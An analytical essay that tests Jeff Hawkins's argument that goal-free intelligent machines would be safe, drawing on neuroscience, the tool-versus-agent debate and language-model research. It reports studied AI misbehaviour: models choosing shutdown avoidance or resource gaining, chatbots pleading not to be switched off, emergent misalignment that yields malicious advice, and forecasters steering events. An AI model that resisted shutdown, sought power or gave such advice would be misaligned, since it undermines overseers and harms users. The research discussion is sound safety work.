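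Play is especially interesting because a young rat can get through the day without it. In *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats* (1994), Panksepp and colleagues found that when both rats lacked a cortex, they pinned each other about half as often and for less time. When only one lacked a cortex, the number of pins was normal, and rats without a cortex invited others to play as much as intact rats did. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw, in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, likewise found that rats without a cortex attacked their playmates as often as intact rats and were as likely to defend themselves. They add that pins happen only when the defender uses particular tactics. The drop in pinning therefore probably reflects how the rats wrestled rather than how much they wanted to.

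Experiments on intact animals suggest the same thing. Stimulating the midbrain or the region just above it, which includes the hypothalamus, often produces whole, natural-looking behaviours such as exploring or defending. Stimulating higher or lower regions tends to produce fragments of behaviour.

It is less clear how far these results apply to people. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* argues that primates depend on the cortex much more than rats do, and that a human without one is mostly a living body with no mind. Merker acknowledges that massive damage to both sides of the cortex usually leaves adults in a persistent vegetative state, but replies that such damage also disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex.

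In his example of this kind of disruption, a cat that loses the visual areas on one side of its cortex stops responding to anything it sees on the opposite side. If a surgeon then damages part of the midbrain, the cat can again turn towards moving objects on that side, though it still cannot tell patterns apart. The first operation had upset a midbrain system that could still support some responses to sight, and the second partly restored the balance. The loss of a behaviour after cortical damage is therefore weak evidence that the cortex alone produced it.

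Merker also looked at children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. He read more than 26,000 messages in an online group for their carers, and in 2004 he spent a week with five families and filmed four hours of video. The children smiled, laughed and cried in response to events around them. They preferred certain people, toys and tunes, and some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or pressed switches to start a favourite toy.

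These observations are informal. Merker had no comparison group, and devoted carers may read too much into a child's smile. The children also usually have some cortex left. Merker replies that this remaining tissue probably does not explain their behaviour, because it more often belongs to visual areas than to hearing areas, yet the children generally hear better than they see.

Merker concludes that such children are conscious, which many neuroscientists would dispute. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that people need a cortex to feel anything, and describes arguments like Merker's as overreaching. Hawkins needs only the claim that circuits outside the neocortex can make an animal seek food, safety or company, and the rats' behaviour supports that whether or not they feel anything.

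But the fact that rats stay motivated without a neocortex can't show that the neocortex has no motives. It may be one of several sources of motivation.

### Values and goals inside the cortex

Recordings from intact animals suggest that the neocortex contributes a good deal to goals. In 2006 the neurobiologists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad let monkeys choose between juices in varying amounts while recording from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the neocortex just above the eyes. Their main finding, according to Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006), was that some neurons there assign values to different goods on a common scale.

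Suppose a monkey is equally willing to take one drop of grape juice or three drops of apple juice. The exchange rate is then:

value of 1 drop of grape = value of 3 drops of apple

On this scale, six drops of apple juice are worth two drops of grape. A neuron that tracks the value of the monkey's choice should respond about equally to both, although the juices differ in taste and quantity. The neurons Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found also responded the same way whether a juice was on the left or the right, so they were not simply preparing a movement.

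The finding is hard to reconcile with Hawkins's story about the tigers, in which the neocortex reports its options "calmly and without value". A defender could say that the neurons only registered a preference that another part of the brain had formed and would act on. According to WashU Medicine, the 2006 experiment could not show whether the neurons drove the monkeys' choices.

In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (2020), Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues tested this by offering mice different juices in varying amounts and using light to switch off a related area of cortex. The relative value the mice placed on the juices then changed erratically, and their choices became more variable, so the area was helping them compare the juices. The result does not show that it also produced their desire to drink, which may have come from thirst signals elsewhere.

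The front of the neocortex also keeps goals active while an animal works towards them. In a commentary on Merker's article, Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues describe how this depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release. Steady release seems to help an animal hold a goal in mind. Brief bursts, which begin about a tenth of a second after something unexpected, help it update the goal. An animal that can't maintain a goal is easily distracted, and one that can't update it persists with a plan that no longer makes sense. Keeping a goal active therefore involves both the cortex, which holds the goal, and the midbrain, which affects how long it lasts.

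The neocortex and the basal ganglia share decisions in a similar way, through loops that connect them. In an example from Cisek, an animal that sees fruit must choose whether to walk or reach. He thinks the basal ganglia may make that choice, and that once the animal is reaching, neurons in the cortex determine which fruit it grasps. He concludes that the brain has many mechanisms for selecting actions and no single system for making decisions.

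Hawkins attributes a motor output to every column in the neocortex. This also connects the neocortex to action more closely than his favourite comparison, a road map, suggests, because a map has no connection to the steering wheel. The output is not itself a goal, since a column could propose a movement without preferring any result.

Cisek's account also raises doubts about Hawkins's first premise, that intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world. Cisek thinks the brain evolved as a set of feedback loops, each of which makes an animal act until it has removed whatever prompted the action, such as hunger or a looming shadow. In his view, object recognition developed to help animals choose between actions, so "edible item" was a more useful category than "apple". Dayan makes a similar point about the carpet, whose texture is mostly not worth modelling. Hawkins can still define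 intelligence his way, but in animals, needs seem to have influenced what went into the model from the beginning.

### Damasio's patients

Hole cites Damasio's patients as evidence that the neocortex needs emotions to create goals. These patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes and overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave such patients a gambling game with four decks of cards. Every card from two of the decks paid $100, but occasional large penalties led to a net loss of $250 for every ten cards. Cards from the other two decks paid only $50, but the penalties were smaller, and ten cards brought a net gain of $250. Over 100 cards, healthy players moved towards the decks with the smaller payments, while the patients kept going back to the losing decks. In later experiments,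 healthy players began to sweat slightly before they chose from a losing deck, but the patients did not.

Damasio took this to mean that emotional signals from the body normally steer people away from options that have hurt them before. Another possible explanation is that the patients had trouble giving up a preference they had just formed, which the game requires because the losing decks begin with a run of wins. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards in 2005 to remove that run, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people.

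On either reading, the patients support the idea that a person can know a lot and use that knowledge badly. They are still intelligent by Hawkins's definition. But their damage was in the neocortex, so they do not support his division between a neocortex without goals and an old brain that supplies them. The damaged area may generate values, or it may connect values from elsewhere to what the person knows. The patients also still had some goals, since they kept playing and presumably wanted to win.

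Another of Damasio's patients is evidence against one theory that places feelings in the cortex. Some researchers believe people become aware of themselves as feeling beings in the insula, a cortical area that an infection had destroyed on both sides of this patient's brain. When asked what it would mean if the patient's mind belonged to somebody else, the patient replied, "When was the transplant, I mean, the brain transplant?" *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reports the interview and concedes that it refutes only theories that depend on the insula.

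### Where cortical values come from

Much of the answer depends on how neurons in the cortex get the values they represent. They might produce preferences by themselves, or pass on whatever the hypothalamus and brainstem are signalling at that moment. They might also learn from those signals what is worth having, and later work out values without much help. A neuron in an adult monkey that responds strongly to grape juice could be doing any of these.

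Learning from outside signals is the most plausible explanation. Evolution can't have given a monkey an exchange rate between grape juice and apple juice, so the animal must have learned it. Hunger changes how some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques respond to tastes, which suggests that their activity reflects the body's needs. As Byrnes points out, taste signals also reach a cluster of neurons in the brainstem, where innate circuits could respond to sweetness by sending a reward signal to the cortex.

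The brain's wiring does not settle whether the neocortex makes its own values. According to *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices*, the orbitofrontal cortex receives direct input from the primary taste cortex. Someone who believes the neocortex does make its own values could argue that they arise somewhere between these two areas.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Researchers would give young animals two unfamiliar flavours with no food value and stimulate reward circuits in the midbrain after one of them. If neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex came to signal a higher value for that flavour, and the ranking changed when the researchers switched the stimulation to the other, signals from outside the cortex would be setting the values. The researchers could then silence the reward circuits. If the ranking survived, the cortex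 or something connected to it must have stored it. If the ranking vanished at once, the cortex had probably been passing on a signal as it arrived.

A more direct test of Hawkins's second premise would be to block the outside signals from the start and see whether the neurons developed stable preferences anyway. If they did, and the block was complete, that would be strong evidence against the premise. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because dopamine also affects movement and attention. An animal without it might fail to form preferences just because it hardly explored the flavours.

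If the cortex does learn its values from outside signals, Hawkins is right about where they originate but wrong to think that a mature neocortex lacks them. If surgeons could separate an adult's neocortex from the old brain and keep it working, it would still contain decades of learned preferences and might go on using them to rank options. Only a neocortex that had never learned from rewards would lack values. Hawkins's Mars robots would therefore have values if they learned their jobs from rewards, as animals do.

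### What the safety argument needs from the brain

Engineers can separate a model from its goals whether or not the brain does. A chess program can store the rules in one file and the instruction to prefer winning in another. If a programmer deletes the instruction, the program can still work out what position each move leads to. Hawkins could therefore be wrong about the orbitofrontal cortex and still be right that people can build a machine that models the world without having goals.

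Hawkins's claim about how a copy of the neocortex will behave depends on the neuroscience. If real columns acquire values as they learn, leaving out the amygdala will not by itself keep values out of the copy. Engineers would also have to control what signals the artificial columns receive during training and check what those columns have stored.

Nobody has observed a neocortex learning without drives, so the brain also provides no working example of the machine Hawkins has in mind. Every neocortex that has learned a rich model of the world did so in an animal that was at times hungry, curious or afraid. Drives can operate without a neocortex, however. Experimenters have observed hundreds of rats that lacked one groom, mate and wrestle.

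## Will designers leave goals out?

Engineers may be able to build a model of the world that has no goals, even though evolution never did. But Hawkins's conclusion that intelligent machines are safe also depends on designers choosing not to give them dangerous goals. Designers have at least two reasons to add goals. Customers want machines that finish a job, and goals may make a machine better at learning and thinking.

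### The cost of waiting for a person

Hawkins's own examples are of machines that would need to keep working at a task. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he looked forward to care robots that help people at home, and suggested that a thousand or ten thousand robotic engineers might prepare Mars for human settlers. A care robot that only predicted falls would be little help to someone who had already fallen. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so a robotic engineer that needed approval from Earth for every step would spend most of its time waiting.

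Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows a person the best one. He pointed out that programmers can nearly always separate working out the best action from carrying it out, so they can build a tool instead of an agent.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that they will build the agent because it is what people want. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route would really like to arrive without driving. Companies also lose time whenever a machine has to wait for a person, and Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to work out how much:

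greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that the person takes

If a person accounts for half the time in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed. The firm's incentive to remove the person grows as the machine gets faster. Suppose a machine takes ten minutes to make a plan and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Without the check, the firm works twice as fast. If a faster machine plans in one minute, dropping the check cuts the total from eleven minutes to one, so the firm works eleven times as fast.

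The person may eventually contribute nothing. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. According to Gwern, from about 2007 teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the human on the other side, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. Human checks may stay useful for longer in medicine or law, where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

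A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner who asks an AI for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The title is misleading, because the tool could give this advice with no more desire to become an agent than Hawkins's map has.

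As Gwern notes, the engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that tools for narrow tasks would prevail economically over general agents, despite the advantages of agency. For example, a hospital that wants its scans read has no obvious need for a machine that can also manage the hospital. Drexler still takes the danger from agents seriously, and in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that his intention "is not to disregard agent-focused concerns".

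The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers a different reply in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). Someone driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, but the forklift doesn't decide what to lift. Barak thinks a person or another program can use a language model's intelligence in the same way. When readers asked about Gwern's essay, he agreed that agents would be useful and that people would build them, but argued that most of their intelligence would come from a predictor trained on a fixed collection of text. Training can make trillions of small corrections to such a predictor, which would take far too long if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9 percent of the computing that went into models like GPT-3.5.

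Barak's reply supports Hawkins's view that intelligence can exist without goals, but gives much less support to his view that the resulting machines will be safe, because a powerful predictor makes powerful agents easy to build. One company can do the expensive training, and many others can then add their own goals. Barak thinks many agents with competing goals are more likely than a single dominant one, but says this might not be any safer.

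### Choosing what to learn

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because learning involves decisions. Suppose a program has to find the melting point of a material to within one degree, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. If it learns from tests at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand tests. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each test, so ten are enough. In a simple problem like this one, choosing the examples reduces the number needed for an error of *ε* from about 1/*ε* to about log(1/*ε*).

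The Go program AlphaGo is a more impressive case. It first reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves of human players. It became superhuman after it began playing against itself, because it could then try positions that never appeared in the human games.

Gwern gives good reasons to think that a purely passive learner will fall behind one that acts, and Hawkins can hardly object, since he holds that a column learns by moving its sensor. But these reasons don't show that the more successful system must have goals in the outside world. Choosing the next temperature to test is very different from wanting to run a factory. Bengio's Scientist AI, for example, would estimate which experiments were worth doing and leave people to do them.

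A learner that starts with no knowledge has a further problem, because it can't yet tell which experiences will be useful. Programmers met this problem in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points. A program that moves at random almost never scores, so it has nothing to learn from. Researchers made progress by adding an artificial form of curiosity, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. In one common version, the bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits:

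bonus ∝ 1 / √(number of visits)

The program earns ten times as much reward for its first visit to a room as for its hundredth, so it has a reason to explore long before it scores any points.

The same problem lies behind Byrnes's view that a brain-like machine needs built-in curiosity. In *Two subsystems* he adds that its designers could probably switch this drive off once the machine had learned the value of looking for information. They may also be able to switch off the early drive to attend to people and language, which he compares to how the human brainstem seems to direct a newborn's attention to faces. This somewhat helps Hawkins's argument, since some drives might be needed only during training. It fits less well with his claim that a machine's goals are the ones people gave it, because the trained machine would keep seeking information for reasons it had worked out itself.

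### Choosing what to think

Byrnes was once enthusiastic about building a tool AI that learned only by prediction, roughly a neocortex without a reward signal. He lost some of that enthusiasm because he doubted that people would settle for tools when they could have robots. He also came to suspect that a system without rewards could not become very competent, because it would not learn which thoughts to think.

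He starts from the idea that the brain keeps the parts of its model that make correct predictions and discards the rest. This works well for predictions about the weather, but not for predictions about what the brain is about to do, because these make themselves true. If the brain predicts "I will move my arm" and the prediction drives the arm muscles, the arm moves and the prediction is correct.

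Predictive accuracy can't show which thoughts are useful. Suppose a student facing a geometry question predicts "I will draw a diagonal" and then draws one. The prediction was right, but "I will count the letters in the question" would have been just as right if the student had done that instead. A reward for solving the problem can show which habit is better, and over many problems it teaches the student to break a question into parts and abandon approaches that aren't working. Byrnes thinks a machine without rewards could still give immediate answers but would struggle with problems that need a strategy.

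He holds this view tentatively and doesn't want to discourage people from looking for a way around it. One way might be for a machine to learn good strategies by predicting the writing of people who already use them. Those people learned their strategies with the help of rewards, so the machine would be using the results of their drives without having any of its own. It is unclear how far the machine could surpass those people this way.

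### How Monty decides where to move

Hawkins's colleagues had to choose how their software, Monty, would direct its attention. Its learning modules do this by sending out goal states, each of which is currently a position and orientation for a sensor to reach.

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested goal states as a way to tell similar objects apart. Suppose a module has narrowed its guesses to a mug and a soup can. It lays its model of the mug over its model of the can, lined up at the place where it believes the sensor is. For each point *i* on the mug, it finds the nearest point *j* on the can, and then it picks the point on the mug for which this distance is greatest:

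point to test = the *i* that maximises min<sub>*j*</sub> ‖mug<sub>*i*</sub> − can<sub>*j*</sub>‖

If a point on the mug's side is 2 millimetres from the can and a point on the handle is 40 millimetres away, the module sets a goal state of having the sensor at the handle. When several modules send goal states at once, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence, which depends on how much evidence that module has for its best guess.

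The benefit was small. In simulated tests with 77 household objects, Monty identified 96.4 percent correctly with this method and 95.6 percent without it, and the median number of steps it needed to reach a confident answer fell from 30 to 28. Monty already did well without it because another built-in rule made its sensor follow edges and curves, as a person's finger might.

Leadholm and colleagues stress that the method needs no reward signal and works on a new object as soon as Monty has learned its shape. They compare this to the psychologist Edward Tolman's rats, which learned the layout of mazes without food rewards. Monty is therefore evidence that a machine can learn and move intelligently without rewards. But it avoids Byrnes's problem only because its programmers wrote down what makes a movement useful. They could do this for mugs and soup cans, but nobody knows how to write a similar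 rule for proving theorems or running a business. Leadholm and colleagues think their approach is compatible with learning from reward, and leave combining the two to future research.

Monty's present goals are about as harmless as goals can be, but its makers intend it to change the world as well as sense it. To show how a larger system might plan, Clay and colleagues describe a person who wants more energy, which they call an "innate requirement" at the highest level. A module that models alertness sets the goal of making coffee. It passes this goal to a module that models the kitchen, which calls on another that models the coffee machine, and so on until only simple movements remain. The modules work out everything except the wish for more energy. In a person, that wish comes from the body, so anyone who built such a machine would have to give it a different top-level goal.

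### LeCun's cost module

LeCun, who argued with Zador that AI has no need of a survival instinct, puts drives into his own design. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a machine in which one component proposes a series of actions and a world model predicts what they would lead to. A cost module then scores the predicted results, and the machine looks for the actions with the lowest cost:

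cost = intrinsic cost + learned estimate of future intrinsic cost

The intrinsic cost plays the role that pain, hunger and pleasure play in an animal. LeCun would hard-wire it so that learning could not change it. He suggests making the cost low when the machine is fully charged or encounters something new, and high when it is close to a fire. These are sensible choices, since a robot needs power to work and is expensive to replace if it burns. But a robot that keeps itself charged and avoids damage has a modest version of the survival instinct that LeCun and Zador said AI systems would not evolve. Its designers would have added it on purpose, with no hostile intent and probably without thinking it dangerous.

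The design does have a safety advantage, because engineers would know where the drives were and could change them. They would have less control over the other half of the formula, the estimate of future cost, because it comes from experience, like the scores in Byrnes's Judge. The machine would rely on this estimate whenever an action's consequences lay further ahead than it could predict in detail.

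### From predicting text to doing tasks

Language models are the best evidence of what companies do with a predictor. They first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Their makers then trained them further with rewards, though they could have sold access to the predictor alone.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model trained on prediction and set it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. DeepSeek rewarded an experimental version, R1-Zero, for correct answers in the required format, without showing it how to reason. R1-Zero's score on a demanding American mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. It also began to write longer chains of reasoning and sometimes reconsidered an earlier step.

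This is close to what Byrnes would expect, since the reward taught the model which thoughts were worth having. It also fits Barak's account, because the model had learned a great deal from text before it received any reward. Hawkins could add that a model that solves mathematics problems is still only answering questions.

Companies now train models to act as well. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI employee's description of Codex, the company's software engineering agent, which consists of a model and a "harness", the instructions and tools that let it carry out tasks. According to the employee, OpenAI trains the Codex models with the harness in place, so they learn to use tools and to work in repeated cycles of acting and checking. Bengio and colleagues had warned that a user could turn a finished predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next. OpenAI trains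 the Codex models for that role before any user sees them.

Agents quickly became central to the AI business. *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a newsletter article from early 2026, says that when people discussed their results with the latest models, they meant models running coding agents such as Claude Code. It also reports that subscription software companies had lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, which it attributes to fears that coding agents would make their products obsolete. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so this figure is a poor measure of how much work agents were doing, but it suggests that investors no longer saw agents as a distant possibility.

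*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says companies make AI agentic because it is good business and users want it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, are among the industry's fiercest critics, but people selling AI would probably give the same explanation. Gwern's 2016 forecast has held up well, although Gwern put more weight on learning from action and less on prediction than the makers of language models did at first.

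### The AI itself and how people apply it

Hawkins has a reply that covers all these cases. He told Fridman that what a machine is for "depends on the application" and is not inherent in the modelling system. If people give a machine a bad goal, they have applied the technology poorly. He accepts this danger and compared it to that of computers in the wrong hands, which people live with because computers are so useful. He recommends constant vigilance and, where a profitable use could do great harm, regulation.

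The history of Codex and DeepSeek doesn't refute this, because the companies added the rewards deliberately, as Hawkins says people would have to. His distinction also matters for policy. If intelligence itself were the danger, the only safe course would be to stop building it. If the danger comes from particular goals and powers, a government could allow a machine that reads scans and forbid one that trades shares without supervision. Governments already regulate aircraft and medicines in roughly this way without ending their use.

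The distinction is much less useful for judging how dangerous the machines will be. If most machines in use have goals, we learn little about their danger from the safety of a machine without any. Hawkins's two categories also leave out cases like Byrnes's company-running machine, whose goal looked harmless when people assigned it. Hawkins can't rule out such cases by pointing out that a map is harmless, so he has to return to his claims that machines will accept later requests and that people will be able to stop them.

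It is also becoming harder to separate a machine from its application by looking inside the machine. A traveller's destination is separate from the map, and LeCun's engineers could at least read the cost module. But when a company trains a language model with rewards, the training changes the same network that holds the model's knowledge, so there is no separate set of goals for an inspector to examine or an engineer to remove.

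Regulation would also have to overcome the commercial pressure that Gwern describes. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to remain. Byrnes doubts that people could agree to use only tools unless they had conclusive proof that agents would cause a catastrophe. Hawkins wants governments to be ready to restrain profitable uses of AI, but he also assures them that the machines pose no existential threat of their own, which would give legislators who believed him less reason to act.

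## Can a system trained only to predict acquire goals?

Hawkins's third premise is that a machine will have only the final goals its designers put into it. R1-Zero's behaviour does not test this, because DeepSeek rewarded it on purpose. A system trained only to predict is a better test. It would count against the premise if such a system came to favour some outcomes over others, or began choosing actions to bring one about, without anyone intending it. Researchers have suggested that this could happen when forecasts influence events, when a system learns to predict people who have goals, or when training produces a network that plans. One theory of the brain treats action itself as a kind of prediction.

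### Forecasts that influence events

Suppose a newspaper publishes a program's estimate of the chance of a run on a particular bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the estimate is 2 percent, nearly everyone stays calm and the chance of a run is 2 percent. If it is 50 percent, enough people panic that the chance becomes 50 percent. Both forecasts are *stable points*, meaning that each is accurate once the newspaper publishes it.

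Programmers often score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. A lower loss is better. The expected losses are:

forecast of 2 percent: 0.02 × 3.91 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.10

forecast of 50 percent: 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69 ≈ 0.69

The forecasts are equally honest, but the second has about seven times the loss, because a run with an even chance of happening is hard to predict. If engineers try out many versions of the program in different towns and keep the ones with the lowest loss, they will tend to keep versions that publish 2 percent. They will have selected a program that steers towards the more predictable outcome, although no one asked for one that prevents bank runs. The program might simply tend to publish low numbers. It might also have learned to work out which forecast will make events easiest to predict,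 in which case it would have a goal that nobody gave it.

Log loss rewards predictable outcomes whether or not they are safe. A stable point at a 98 percent chance of failure would score exactly as well as one at 2 percent, where depositors stay calm. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank with stable points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. The expected log loss is about 0.33 at both 10 and 90 percent, so selecting a program for low log loss would not favour the safer of those two outcomes.

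The forecast with the lowest loss may not even be accurate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With some simple numbers, their example becomes:

chance of heads = 0.7 + 0.1 × (forecast − 0.5)

The only accurate forecast is about 72.2 percent. But if the loss is squared error, a forecast of 75 percent gives the lowest expected loss, even though the coin then lands heads only 72.5 percent of the time. Exaggerating makes the forecast a little less accurate, but it also makes the coin slightly more predictable, which lowers the loss by more than the inaccuracy raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe this as the difference between learning and steering.

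Training a program on fixed past data creates no pressure for it to influence the events it predicts. Suppose the program learns from a file of old banking records. When it makes a forecast for a bank in 1974, the file already contains what happened to that bank. Changing the forecast from 5 percent to 2 percent changes the loss on that record but cannot change the record. In the coin example, if the forecast had no effect on the coin, the accurate forecast of 70 percent would also have the lowest loss.

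The finished program could still affect the world. If it takes into account that depositors will read its forecast, it has to settle on one that will still be accurate after they react. Oesterheld and colleagues note that accidents such as the program's starting state would decide which forecast that is. It might publish the one that causes a run, even though its training had not favoured runs.

Retraining on new data can have the same result. In their example, if a program starts by forecasting a 30 percent chance of a run, runs happen about 25 percent of the time, and if engineers keep retraining it to match the results, its forecast drifts down towards 10 percent. If it starts at 70 percent, runs happen about 72 percent of the time and its forecast drifts up towards 90. Each round of retraining treats the latest results as fixed, so no step compares a calm town with a panicking one. *The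 Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of programs that learn continuously also settle on stable points. But these points can be bad, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where such methods converge on the model with the highest loss.

If engineers choose between versions of a predictor by their accuracy after release, the pressure to steer events returns. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection for their predictor for this reason. Checking the forecasts against events might not expose the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

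### Predicting people who have goals

A language model learns from text that people wrote for their own reasons. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that predicting such text well involves inferring what the writer believes and wants. One piece of evidence is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. When the researchers fixed that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. Although the network was trained only to predict and had no use for the products, it had learned to represent an attitude and write text that expressed it.

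Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe chatbots in similar terms in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They imagine a chatbot playing twenty questions. A person would think of an object and stick to it, but if the user regenerates the chatbot's final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. They suggest that a model likewise keeps many possible characters open, and that when a chatbot pleads not to be switched off, it is playing a character who wants to live.

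This is only limited reassurance, as Shanahan and his co-authors recognise, because a chatbot that can send emails or spend money may do real harm while playing a part. It also shows a weakness in Hawkins's comparison with a map. Drawing an army's route on a map does not move the army, but when a language model predicts what a blackmailer would write next, the prediction is itself a blackmail letter, and a program that sends the model's output will deliver it.

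Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how much a pure predictor's behaviour depends on the characters in its training text. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and varied only the text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in thousands of imagined situations. One action was what its developers would want, and the other would help an AI with almost any aim, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. They took some questions from articles and wrote matching stories to train two of the models. They took the other questions from textbooks and wrote no stories for them.

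| Training text | Undesired choices, article questions | Undesired choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would make the undesired choice half the time, so 45 percent is weak evidence that ordinary text makes a predictor seek power. The stories of badly behaved AI also had no effect on the textbook questions. The fall to 9 and 6 percent is much more striking, because the encouraging stories that caused it made up only about one percent of the training text. The effect persisted after Tice and colleagues trained all the models in the same way to be assistants. Given the same prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the encouraging stories made the undesired choice 9 percent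 of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

These models answered multiple-choice questions and did not carry out plans. The test measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave, and it does not show that a predictor wants anything. But if a company used such a predictor to operate a computer, the machine's behavior would depend partly on stories its engineers had never read, which would be inconsistent with Hawkins's third premise.

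### Insecure code and bad advice

Later training can also change a model's behaviour far more widely than its trainers intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions it did so about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the training examples presented the insecure code as educational.

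The further training, like the original training, consisted of predicting the next piece of text, so no one had rewarded the model for malice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

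They then used a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, and linked one feature to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the altered models behave better. They concluded that the bad advice had brought out a type of character already present in the model, which fits Shanahan's account of role play.

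Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that explanation. They argue that the model generalises from its examples to similar questions rather than switching to a new personality. Before any harmful training, they measured how close each test question was to the harmful examples in the model's internal representation. After training, closer questions drew more malicious answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting the bad advice as code, or the insecure code as advice, cut the effect by about half. The scores came from an AI judge that agreed only moderately with human raters, but the pattern held across several families of models.

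Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and reported that stopping training early usually prevented it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found some decline in all four model families it tested, but these included two very large Qwen models, so the results may not conflict.

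The effect can be hard to remove, although Wang and colleagues suppressed it with only 200 harmless examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that were trained on 10,000 examples of good behaviour and passed the usual tests, yet still gave some malicious answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with nearly the same overall rate of bad answers could misbehave in quite different ways, so a single score can hide what a model has learned.

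Wang's and Li's teams altered models that had already been trained as assistants, so their results do not show what a pure predictor would do. Wang's team also used a version of GPT-4o without safety training, but it too had learned to answer requests. There is some evidence that pretraining matters. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a pretrained model's internal activity could help predict which questions would later draw bad answers.

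Calling the malicious answers a goal would also be a stretch, since recommending a bank robbery is very different from planning one. The experiments are stronger evidence against Hawkins's assumption that designers know what they are putting into a system, because Betley's team chose every training example and still did not foresee the result.

### Preferences between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for something closer to goals. They asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeated this for many pairs, and checked whether the answers fitted a single scale of value, or utility. Their formula allows for some inconsistency:

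probability of choosing A over B = Φ((μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>²))

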